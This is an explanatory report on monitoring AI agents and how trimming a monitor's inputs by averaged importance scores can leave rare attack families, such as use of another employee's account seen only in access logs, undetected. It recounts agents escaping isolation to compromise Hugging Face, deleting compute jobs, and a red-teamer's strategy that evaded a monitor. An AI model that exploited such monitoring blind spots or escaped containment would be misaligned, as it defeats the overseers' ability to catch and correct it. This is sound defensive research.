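# Trimming an AI Monitor's Inputs by Average Importance, and the Rare Attacks This Can Miss

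## What a monitor reads and why its inputs get cut

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads records of another AI system's work and scores or flags what looks dangerous. AI companies run monitors over the agents that write their code and help with their research. An agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by calling tools such as a command line or a web browser. A monitor can read records such as the agent's commands, the reasoning it wrote before each command, and the logs of the computers it used. Each separable part of what a monitor receives is called an input. Using an input takes money, time or attention, so designers estimate how much each one helps and drop the ones that help least. This report calls a monitor with all its candidate inputs the full monitor, and the same monitor after the cuts the trimmed monitor.

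### From transcript to response

The best-documented monitors cover agents at work inside the companies that build them. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement. A transcript records what the agent received, wrote and did. A separate model, the monitor, reads the transcript, scores how suspicious it looks, and flags it if the score is above a set threshold. Later filters remove flags that resemble familiar false alarms. Human reviewers read what remains, judge whether the problem is real and choose a response. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. As far as GovAI could tell, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about how they do it.

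Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two monitors, both using the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. The first read only completions, the text the agent produced, including its written reasoning. It covered all completions from the company's most common agent software and 5% of other completions that showed signs of tool use. The second monitor also read the prompts, which hold the task and the conversation so far. It covered 25% of exchanges in which the common agent software acted through a tool, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic and 0.02% of all traffic, plus whatever the first monitor had flagged. Because a typical transcript contains many actions, Anthropic estimated that the sample still included most prompts from the common software. Even so, unflagged exchanges outside the sample went only to the monitor that lacked the prompts, so Anthropic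 was in effect paying to monitor prompts only part of the time.

A second stage then discarded 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor had flagged and summarized the rest. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. When they found something, staff discussed it on the company's internal messaging system and decided how much effort it deserved. They might reverse the damage, search for similar actions, patch the monitor or change how the company trains its models.

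Cases can drop out at any of these steps. Anthropic added five transcripts from an internal red-team exercise (people playing the attacker) to a day's traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on. In real use, Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer through the pipeline, probably because the second stage focused on more serious kinds of risk.

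OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that starts from a different input, the model's internal activity. Small classifiers check this activity at every token, the word-sized unit in which a language model reads and writes. They pass anything worrying to more expensive automated investigators, which examine tool actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity.

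OpenAI built this wider monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when agents in its internal evaluations broke out of their isolation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' reasoning and could have warned its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody was running them on those evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it similarly extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Wider coverage multiplies the cost of every input, which is one reason to expect more trimming.

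### The inputs and what they cost

| Input | What it contains | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | The user's request, standing instructions, earlier conversation | Context length; privacy, since requests can hold personal or confidential material |
| Actions and tool results | Commands, file edits, and whatever the tools returned | Compute and context length, both growing with every step |
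| Written reasoning | What the agent wrote to itself before acting | Compute; reviewer time when a flag rests on ambiguous thoughts |
| Final output | The answer, code or report that the agent hands over | Little to read, but often slow for a reviewer to verify |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the agent's model as it runs | Almost no compute; requires access to the model, and a reviewer cannot read them directly |
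| Access and network logs | Records of accounts, files and connections, from outside the transcript | Collection, storage, matching to transcripts; privacy |
| The monitor's own instructions | The description of what counts as harmful | Context length, paid again at every check |

Compute is the easiest of these costs to price. Ferrao and Kumar trained small monitors that give a score without writing out any reasoning first. The larger one costs about $0.18 per 1,000 transcripts if its chip is rented at a long-term discount and never sits idle. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest reasoning monitor in their comparison, costs 532 times as much, or roughly $95 per 1,000. The test transcripts were short compared with those from real agent work. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. Reading the input accounts for nearly all the cost of a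 monitor that only returns a score, and Ferrao and Kumar say that removing tokens from long transcripts is the most promising way to reduce that cost further.

Delay matters most when an agent must wait for a monitor to approve an action, as in the automatic modes of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. In these modes, a false alarm blocks harmless work, and after repeated blocks the agent stops until the user responds. In offline monitoring, the agent doesn't wait, and delay instead postpones the discovery of an attack.

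Longer inputs can also make a monitor less accurate. Anthropic's then-current monitor flagged 87% of the transcripts in a hard monitoring benchmark. When Anthropic added 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each transcript, the monitor flagged 63%. When it added another 200,000 after the transcript, the monitor flagged 32%, although Anthropic noted that this last test was less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times within a transcript. The benchmark had only 20 cases. On a broader internal set, the same monitor caught 87% with either 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of padding. On difficult cases, then, trimming irrelevant text may help a monitor catch more, as well as making it cheaper to run.

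How much an input helps depends partly on the model that reads it. Ferrao and Kumar gave their monitors either a compact instruction or a full written specification of harmful behaviour. The specification made the prompts 9.4% longer. They scored each monitor on how well it ranked harmful transcripts above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect. The specification raised the larger monitor's score from 0.922 to 0.942 but did not improve the smaller monitor's score.

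There is clearer evidence for letting a monitor read the agent's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) compared three versions of a monitor across a broad set of tests at OpenAI. One read only the reasoning, another read only the actions, tool results and final answer, and the third read everything. The reasoning-only monitor did much better than the one without reasoning, and the monitor that read everything generally did best. These results are averages over many tests, so they don't show which cases a monitor could catch only from the actions. The reasoning also may not stay useful. Ferrao and Kumar kept both reasoning and activations out of their monitors because future models may reason without writing anything down, and because training can reshape activations to evade the classifiers that read them.

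Privacy is harder to quantify. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a move towards keeping data from Anthropic's most capable models for 30 days, to detect campaigns that look harmful only across many requests. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing would lose that arrangement. The blog also describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it because no monitoring record exists.

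### Two meanings of pruning

Engineers use the word "pruning" for two different operations. Pruning a model's weights removes some of the numbers set by training, so that the model needs less memory or computation. A monitor pruned this way has less capacity to interpret evidence but still receives all of it. Pruning a monitor's inputs leaves the model unchanged but removes some of what it reads, such as the access log, part of the transcript, or a section of its instructions. If the missing log held the only trace of an attack, the monitor cannot recover that evidence, however capable it is.

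This report is about removing inputs from a monitor. It uses weight pruning as evidence by analogy, because engineers also commonly judge pruning by its effect on average performance, and the damage can concentrate in unusual cases.

### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. When the base rate is tiny, even a seemingly low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

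If a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 1,000,000 transcripts, 10 of which are harmful, it flags 9 of the harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Roughly one flag in 1,100 is real. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week, as Anthropic's did, would need nearly four years to read all the flagged transcripts. A second stage that discards 95% of the flags but keeps the nine harmful transcripts would cut this to about ten weeks. For the team to read all the false alarms in one week, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of 0.005%.

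Anthropic's two monitors each flagged about 1% of internal traffic in their current versions, so the figure in the example is realistic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company's larger search for agents that had reached the open internet marked 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, just under 2% of the total, and took until August to find an incident from January. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting something in one transcript is different from raising a usable alert across millions.

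In practice, reviewers' capacity determines the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the tolerable false-positive rate as fixed by review capacity, and cites earlier work in which people could audit only 2% of transcripts. An input can therefore help by revealing harmful cases that the monitor would otherwise miss, or by clearing harmless ones so that reviewers have more time for the rest.

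Overall recall still leaves out a lot, because harmful cases differ in the traces they leave. An agent that quietly weakens a test leaves evidence in the code, while one that uses a borrowed password may leave nothing odd except an entry in an access log. An attack family is a group of harmful behaviours that leave similar traces, so a monitor tends to catch them using the same inputs. Family recall is the share of cases within one such family that a monitor flags, and it can be zero even when overall recall is high.

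Something similar happened when a staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's pipeline. Anthropic grouped the medium-effort attacks by strategy and gave its current monitor a score of 7.5 out of 10, based on how many strategies largely failed to get past it. The monitor caught approximately none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. These groups are not quite attack families, because they are based on the attacker's method rather than the traces an attack leaves, but a single average over all the attacks would still have hidden the monitor's failure against that strategy.

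Designers rank inputs by average importance, which is how much each one improves the monitor's results over a whole evaluation set. But the harmful transcripts the monitor is meant to catch are a small fraction of any realistic set. Suppose that nine of the ten harmful transcripts in the example can be detected from the agent's commands or reasoning, and the tenth only from the access log. Dropping the log changes the verdict on one harmful transcript out of a million transcripts. It also saves storage, shortens the input and may even remove some false alarms, so the log looks like the obvious input to cut based on the average score. But the cut lowers recall from 100% to zero for the family of harmful transcripts that the tenth belongs to.

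## How an input gets its importance score

All the common importance scores start by measuring how well the monitor does when it reads only some of its inputs. N is the full set of inputs, S is any selection from them, and v(S) is the monitor's performance on a test set when it reads only S. In the examples below, v(S) is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, but a designer could instead use the ranking score from Ferrao and Kumar's tests or another measure of accuracy.

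*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods differ only in how they remove an input, what they measure after removing it, and how they summarize each input's influence from those measurements. Different choices can give a designer opposite advice about the same access log.

### Taking text away from a monitor

Many statistical models expect a fixed row of numbers, so removing one requires a workaround. A language model accepts text of almost any length, so a designer can delete the access log and run the monitor again. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does something similar, with separate prompt templates for a monitor that reads only the agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. The designer also has to change the instructions, because a monitor whose instructions still mention an access log may treat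 the missing log as suspicious.

The alternative is to replace the input with a neutral stand-in, whose wording affects the score. A line such as "access log unavailable" indicates that evidence is missing, while a sample log of routine activity is false evidence that nothing happened. The sample log will usually make the real log look more important than the "unavailable" line would, because it pushes the monitor towards a wrong verdict instead of leaving it uncertain.

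The designer also has to decide what counts as one input. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) divides prompts into lines of system instructions, task instructions, the user's question and chunks of retrieved text. Finer divisions show more precisely where the useful evidence is, but they create more overlapping inputs.

Deleting text can shift all of a monitor's suspicion scores up or down. The designer should reset the threshold after each removal to keep the false-positive rate the same. Otherwise, a drop in recall may come from the shift in scores rather than the loss of evidence.

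### Leave-one-out, with and without refitting

Leave-one-out importance is the loss in performance when one input goes and all the others stay:

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Scoring inputs by deletion takes little compute. The method in *Jevidence* (2026), which traces a language model's decisions to parts of a document, takes m + 1 passes for m parts: one with all the parts present and one for each deletion. A monitor with seven inputs therefore needs eight runs over the test set. The number of runs becomes a serious problem only when every token counts as an input. For that case, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method whose number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy wanted and not on the length of the prompt, provided the model meets a stability condition.

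Statisticians usually retrain the model after taking the input away. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this version LOCO, for "leave out covariates", and define it through squared prediction error:

LOCO(i) = average error² without input i − average error² with all inputs

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) point out in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* that LOCO compares two fitted models, while some other scores hold a single model fixed. For a small trained monitor like those of Ferrao and Kumar, refitting means training it again without the input. A monitor that runs on a prompt alone has no weights to retrain, so the nearest equivalent is to rewrite its instructions, reset its threshold and delete the input from any worked examples in the prompt. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do the last of these with models that learn from labelled examples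 in their context, removing the variable from both the examples and the test cases.

Suppose a monitor learned to look for stolen passwords in the access log, although the same evidence also appears in the tool results. Deleting the log would greatly reduce recall if the monitor weren't retrained, but might not reduce it at all if it were. The score computed without retraining therefore shows how much the current monitor relies on the log, while the score computed after retraining shows how much the log provides that the other inputs can't. A designer who plans to delete the log and change nothing else needs the score computed without retraining.

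### Permutation and conditional permutation

Permutation importance keeps the input but scrambles it. Each transcript receives the access log of another transcript chosen at random, and the designer measures how far performance falls:

Permutation(i) = v(N) − v(N with input i swapped between transcripts)

This avoids inventing a stand-in, because every log is a real one. But the resulting combinations are often impossible. For example, a log may list files the agent never opened. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes the result as extrapolation, meaning that the model has to make predictions on inputs for which it had little or no training data, and its behaviour is unpredictable. Replacing an input with a constant has the same drawback. A language-model monitor might flag harmless transcripts for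 tampering because the log and the commands disagree, and the designer would then count those false alarms as proof that the log matters.

Conditional permutation is meant to keep the combinations believable by drawing the replacement from contents that input i could plausibly have had, given the rest of the transcript. For a monitor, that could mean swapping logs only between transcripts of the same task, or having another language model write a plausible log from the remaining records. Both methods are approximations, and their quality is hard to check.

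Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional permutation importance and the refitted leave-one-out score may give the same kind of answer. Under squared error and with the best possible predictor, the first is exactly twice the second. In that case, the choice between them depends on whether it is easier to retrain the monitor or to produce realistic replacements for the input. The factor of two does not hold for recall at a threshold.

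### Mean absolute SHAP

SHAP, the most widely used of these methods in the sciences, begins with a single verdict. Let f(x) be the suspicion score that the monitor gives transcript x. For a chosen set of inputs S, the usual version of SHAP keeps the real contents of those inputs, fills in the rest from other transcripts, and averages the resulting scores. The SHAP value φᵢ(x) is the average change in that score when input i joins, with equal total weight on sets of each size. To get one number for the whole monitor, practitioners average over transcripts:

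Mean absolute SHAP(i) = average over x of |φᵢ(x)|

Taking the absolute value keeps increases and decreases in the score from cancelling out. The calculation needs no labels, which helps when confirmed attacks are scarce. However, it measures how much an input moves the score, not whether it moves it in the right direction, so an input that causes many false alarms can rank as high as one that helps detect attacks.

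Researchers commonly discard the lowest-ranked inputs. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that this can be unsafe even when an input's score is exactly zero. Its counterexample has two features whose values always fall on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, even though the function's output depends on that feature. This is possible because SHAP evaluates the function on mixtures of features that lie off the ring, and the function's values there can offset the dependence.

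The proposed remedy is to shuffle every column of the data independently before calculating the scores. A small average score on the shuffled data does guarantee that removing the feature has little effect on average, but the effect could still be large on a few rare transcripts. For a monitor, shuffling means scoring inputs that combine the task from one transcript, the commands from another and the access log from a third. A designer would have to accept many absurd test cases to get this guarantee.

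### The Shapley value of performance

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is v(N). Imagine the inputs arriving one at a time in random order, with a new test of the monitor after each arrival. An input's Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

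Shapley(i) = sum, over every S without i, of (|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with i) − v(S))

In this formula, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number already present before i is added. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Verdinelli and Wasserman observe that, when performance is measured by prediction error, the result is a weighted average of leave-one-out scores from many smaller models.

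An exact calculation needs v(S) for every possible set of inputs, which takes 2ⁿ runs over the test set. Seven inputs require 128 runs, compared with eight for leave-one-out. When there are many more inputs, designers estimate the average from a sample of orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure to decide which sentences to cut from a language model's context. It shuffles the sentences, adds them one by one, credits each with the change it brings, and repeats.

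They also show that if v is known exactly and lies between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ every estimate from M random orders falls within √(2 ln(2n/δ)/M) of the true value. For seven inputs, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this guarantee requires about 4,500 orders. Although that is a worst-case figure, it shows that a designer with seven inputs should just run all 128 sets. For long contexts with many parts, *TracLLM* (2025) finds that sampling performs poorly with few orders and takes a great deal of computation with many.

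### A monitor with two copies of the same evidence

Suppose a monitor reads the transcript's record of the agent's commands (input 1), the computer's record of the same commands (input 2), and an access log (input 3). Recall is 0.80 with either command record alone, and using both doesn't increase it. Adding the access log to any set of these inputs raises recall by 0.05.

| What the monitor reads | Recall |
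|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Access log only | 0.05 |
| Either command record, or both | 0.80 |
| Either command record and the access log | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.85 |

For leave-one-out, the designer starts with all three inputs. Removing input 1 leaves recall at 0.85 because input 2 supplies the same evidence, so input 1 scores 0. Input 2 scores 0 for the same reason. Removing the access log lowers recall to 0.80, so it scores 0.05. Each score is correct, but a designer who cuts every input that scored 0 loses both command records, and recall falls to 0.05.

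Under the Shapley method, input 1 adds 0.80 to recall when it comes before input 2 and nothing when it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so inputs 1 and 2 each score 0.40. The access log adds 0.05 in every order, so it scores 0.05. The scores add up to 0.85, the recall of the full monitor. A designer who cuts the lowest-scoring input now removes the access log, keeps two copies of the same commands, and ends up with a recall of 0.80. The best pair is the access log with either command record, which keeps recall at 0.85.

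Permutation scores also depend on how the monitor uses the two command records. If it flags a transcript when either record looks bad, scrambling one record does not reduce recall. If it has learned to read only input 1, scrambling that input removes nearly all the recall that the commands provide, while scrambling input 2 does not change recall.

The Shapley scores in this example work as Shapley intended. Inputs 1 and 2 get equal credit because they contribute equally, and the credit adds up to the total. But the value of keeping input 1 depends on whether input 2 stays, and a single score for input 1 can't reflect that. Adding the scores of inputs 1 and 2 gives a predicted recall of 0.80 for that pair, which is correct. Adding those of inputs 1 and 3 gives 0.45, but the true recall is 0.85. The sums therefore rank the worse pair first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*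 (2023) makes a related argument about explaining individual predictions: Shapley scores can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones, whereas feature selection has to aim for a set without redundancy.

### The dispute over the Shapley axioms

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a proof that it is the only score that satisfies four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Inputs that contribute equally to every set must score the same. An input that never contributes must score zero. And if the designer adds two measures of performance together, each input's score on the combined measure must be the sum of its scores on the two.

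Verdinelli and Wasserman accept the proof but question whether these conditions suit statistical models. They see no reason for a score to depend on the smaller models in the average, most of which are poor. In the example, a third of the weight in the access log's score comes from a monitor that reads only that log, which nobody would deploy. They also doubt that importance should add up when inputs interact. An averaged score is hard to interpret, whereas a leave-one-out score is the increase in error from dropping the input.

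They also dispute the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated inputs. When d inputs are identical, each receives only 1/d of the credit. If 17 inputs carried the same command record in the example, each would score about 0.047. A rule that cut everything below 0.05 would remove all 17 and leave only the access log, the same failure that leave-one-out produced with two copies.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that a duplicate can also change the scores of unrelated inputs. In a model with two inputs, A and B, A's score gives equal weight to its gain when it arrives first and its gain when it arrives after B. Adding an exact copy of B changes those weights to one third and two thirds, so A's score can change even though the model's predictions and the evidence behind them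 are the same. A monitor's ranking may therefore depend on whether someone listed a log and its backup as one input or two.

They mainly criticize using Shapley values to explain individual predictions, so not every objection applies to a score based on recall. But they also find it unclear whether Shapley-based methods directly show something a data scientist might want to know, which is whether including or excluding a certain feature will improve accuracy. That objection does apply here. Leave-one-out shows this directly for one input at a time.

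Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a stricter test for importance scores, which is that an input should score zero exactly when it adds no information to the others. Shapley values fail this test. In the researchers' illustration, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and only the first affects the outcome, but the second also gets credit. Leave-one-out passes under standard assumptions, but one of these is that no input is an exact function of the others. The researchers suggest first filtering out repeated features or choosing one representative of each group. In the command-record example, that step would remove one record before scoring, and both leave-one-out and Shapley would then give the other 0.80.

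### MinShap: the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that attribution and selection are different scientific questions and need different summaries of the same measurements. Attribution concerns how much an input contributes, and an average suits it. Selection concerns whether the input is redundant once everything else is available. They therefore replace the average with the minimum:

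MinShap(i) = the smallest value of v(S with i) − v(S), over every S without i

The paper illustrates the difference with a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ alone directly determines the outcome, apart from noise. Once X₃ is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Their Shapley values are still above zero: the values for X₁, X₂ and X₃ are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6. The minimum gains are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap keeps only X₃.

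In theory, MinShap gives a zero exactly when leave-one-out does, but it selects inputs more consistently from limited data. Zheng and Raskutti ran 100 simulations on each of four models with 20 input variables and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the selected sets agreed. MinShap scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and leave-one-out between 0.67 and 0.74. Repeating leave-one-out on many half-samples and keeping the inputs it chose most often raised its scores to between 0.72 and 1.00, but took much longer to run.

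MinShap does not solve the problem for the monitor with duplicated commands. Input 1 adds nothing once input 2 is present, and vice versa, so both have a minimum gain of 0. The method assumes there is only one smallest sufficient set of inputs, and exact duplicates break that assumption because such a set could include either copy.

It also assumes that an input which adds nothing to a small set adds nothing to any larger set that contains the small one. This is doubtful for monitors. An access log may look ordinary until it is read with the task description, which reveals that the agent opened files the task didn't require. MinShap would score this log zero because it adds nothing when it is the first input. Leave-one-out would give it a positive score, since the full monitor can't detect the mismatch without it.

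### What Shapley scores are still good for

The case for Shapley values is strongest where inputs overlap. Chen and colleagues find that leave-one-out gives near-zero scores to duplicated sentences, while Shapley values avoid this by also counting the sets in which the duplicate is absent. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same problem in teams of language-model agents. If every agent has a clone, removing any one of them changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives every agent a score of zero. In one case without clones, leave-one-out gave three roles 0, 8 and 0 points, while the reference method gave them 3, 11 and 0. Zheng and Raskutti also say the averaging makes Shapley values more stable when inputs are correlated.

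These advantages help someone decide what to investigate, and a score of 0.40 is a much better warning against deleting both command records than a score of 0. Stability helps less with the final choice, because in the example, following the Shapley scores would mean cutting the access log every time.

The Shapley and leave-one-out scores are more useful together. *ModelLens* (2026), a system for choosing among AI models, compares the two to find inputs that overlap. A model's name and description each help considerably alone but add less in combination. In the monitor example, a Shapley score of 0.40 and a leave-one-out score of 0 likewise indicate that the evidence matters and that the monitor has it more than once.

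A leave-one-out score higher than the Shapley value suggests that an input works only as part of a group. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, note that if a variable helps only in combination with all the others, its Shapley value must be small, but its leave-one-out score need not be. If seven inputs together give a recall of 0.70 and any six or fewer give a recall of zero, each input has a leave-one-out score of 0.70 and a Shapley value of 0.10.

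A designer who suspects that some inputs overlap can check directly by removing them together. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a version of leave-one-out for general use, and suggest growing a group around an input by adding whatever correlates with it most. In the example, removing both command records lowers recall from 0.85 to 0.05, so the pair scores 0.80, although each record scored 0 on its own. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue that the decision should determine the measure, and the table applies that principle to monitors.

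| What the designer wants to know | Measure to use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is this input useful on its own? | v(S) with that input alone | Overlap, and inputs that help only in combination |
| What would the present monitor lose without it? | Leave-one-out without refitting | Evidence held in two places |
| Does it hold evidence found nowhere else? | Leave-one-out with refitting, or conditional permutation | The value of a duplicated pair |
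| Does the present monitor rely on its contents? | Permutation | Distortion from impossible combinations |
| How far does it move the suspicion score? | Mean absolute SHAP | Whether the movement is correct |
| How should inputs share the credit for recall? | Shapley value of v(S) | Which set works best |
| Is it redundant, given limited test data? | MinShap | Exact duplicates, and inputs that help only in combination |
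| Can these inputs go together? | Leave-one-out for the whole group | Overlap with inputs outside the group |

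## Why a low average can hide the input that matters

Whichever measure a designer chooses, it usually gives each input one score, averaged over every attack in the test set. Each attack family counts in proportion to its number of attacks, which limits how high an input can score if it matters only for one small family.

### The ceiling set by a family's share

Let p_k be the share of test attacks that belong to family k. Overall recall is the sum of the family recalls, each multiplied by its share. The loss from removing an input splits up in the same way:

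Average importance(i) = sum, over every family k, of p_k × (fall in family k's recall without input i)

The quantity in brackets is the input's family importance. If input i matters only for family k, every other term is zero. Family k's recall cannot fall by more than 1, so the average importance of input i cannot exceed p_k. An input that is the only protection against 1% of the attacks can score at most 0.01.

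This ceiling also applies to the Shapley value. If an input helps only with family k, its gain can't exceed p_k, whatever order the inputs are added in, so its average gain can't either. Replacing recall with AUROC, the chance that a random harmful transcript gets a higher score than a random harmless one, doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports AUROC separately for four types of attack, covering 108 attacks in total. One language-model monitor scored 0.98, 0.67, 0.46 and 0.73 on the four types. Its weighted average was 0.73, although its score on the third type was below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

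Suppose a red team builds 1,000 test attacks. In family A, the agent slips harmful changes into code. In family B, it sends confidential data out of the company. In family C, it uses another employee's account, which leaves a trace in the access log and almost nowhere else. The table gives recall for the full monitor and two trimmed versions, with each threshold set to give the same false-positive rate.

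| Family | Attacks | Full monitor | Without the access log | Without the task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| B | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| C | 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.918 |

Without the access log, the monitor misses 8 more attacks, so the log scores 0.008. Without the task description, it misses 27 more, so the description scores 0.027, more than three times as much. A designer who cuts the input with the lower average will cut the log. The trimmed monitor then misses nine out of ten attacks in family C. Cutting the task description instead would have lowered recall in family A from 95% to 92%.

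The log would have been removed whatever the result in family C. Even if removing it had reduced recall there to zero, the log would have scored only 0.009, the same as an input whose removal lowers recall in family A by one percentage point.

The ranking also depends on how many attacks of each kind the red team happened to write. If family C had 33 attacks and family A had 877, the two inputs would score about the same. With equal numbers in all three families, the log would score 0.267 and the task description 0.010.

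The average is still the right guide if real attacks arrive in the same proportions as the test attacks and every missed attack does the same damage, because missing 27 is then worse than missing 8. The case for keeping the log depends on at least one of these assumptions being false. If a missed attack in family C does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as one in family A, the log is the better input to keep. That is plausible, since rare events such as large-scale fraud can have effects out of proportion to their number (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023, *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction*). The assumption about proportions is also doubtful, because a red team writes the attacks it can think of, and a real attacker can choose the family that the monitor handles worst.

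The maximum possible score is even lower when accuracy is measured over all transcripts. With 99,000 harmless transcripts added to the test set, the log would score 0.00008, or below zero if it also caused 10 false alarms.

Some methods for selecting inputs treat this effect as an advantage. *CAFE-GB* (2026), a method for choosing the features of malware detectors, splits the data into chunks, scores each feature in every chunk and adds up the scores. The stated aim is to favour features that help consistently and to suppress those that are important only locally or by accident. It is sensible to suppress features that look useful in one chunk by chance, but the sum also suppresses a feature that identifies one rare type of malware, because that feature is important only locally too. *FLEX* (2025), a method for explaining predictions, has a separate category for features with low global but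 high regional importance, and the access log would belong there.

In practice, a detector with a high average can miss one kind of attack completely. *MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of attacks on language models across 40 attack methods, each time testing a detector on a method it had not been trained on. A detector that looked for short runs of text caught 92.7% of attacks overall but none from its worst method. Another, which read the model's internal activity, caught 90.7% overall but 0.5% from its worst method. The paper's own detector caught 81.1% overall and at least 50.4% from every method. When 40 methods have equal weight, missing one entirely lowers the average by only 2.5 percentage points. A buyer comparing average recall would therefore have chosen the text detector, despite its complete failure on one method. The paper compared whole detectors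 rather than inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to inputs.

A designer can expose such failures by calculating recall for each family, if someone has labelled the families. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients. When nobody has labelled such a subset, larger ones can dominate overall recall and AUROC and hide the failure. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that industry leaderboards still rarely break down results by subset.

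### Whether a statistical test would reveal the loss

With 1,000 attacks, the standard error of overall recall is √(0.945 × 0.055 / 1,000), or about 0.007. This is the typical error from testing on a sample of attacks. The log's score of 0.008 is barely larger. If the designer tested the full monitor on one set of 1,000 attacks and the trimmed monitor on another, a difference at least this large would appear about 45% of the time even if the log had no effect.

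Running both monitors on the same attacks is much more sensitive, because the designer can ignore the attacks on which they agree. In the example they disagree on eight attacks, and the full monitor is right each time. If the log made no difference, either monitor would be equally likely to be right in each disagreement. The chance of the same monitor being right all eight times would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008, so the loss is very probably real.

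This calculation assumes that a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, but language models often don't. Suppose random variation turns another 30 catches into misses and another 30 misses into catches. The full monitor now does better on 38 attacks and worse on 30. If the two monitors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.4, so the test no longer shows a loss, even though the trimmed monitor still misses the same eight attacks in family C.

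The designer could run each monitor ten times on every attack and average the results. That would reduce the typical random difference between the two totals from about 8 attacks to about 2.5. Looking at family C separately would take fewer runs. Random changes at the same rate would affect fewer than one of its ten attacks on average, so a fall from nine catches to one would stand out.

Even this comparison can't give a statistically significant result for very small families. With five attacks, the strongest possible result is that the full monitor catches all of them and the trimmed monitor catches none. That gives a probability of 0.06, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Shyalika and colleagues discuss the general problem as the "curse of rarity", meaning that when events are rare enough, the data contain little information about them. They class events with a frequency of up to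 1% as extremely rare. Family C makes up 1% of the attacks and a far smaller share of all transcripts.

A probability of 0.008 shows that the loss of recall is unlikely to be due to chance, but not whether the loss is acceptable. A designer who thinks a shorter input is worth losing 0.8 percentage points of recall will still remove the log.

### Inputs that work only together

Many ranking methods score each variable separately, but *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) shows that a variable that is useless by itself can be useful with others.

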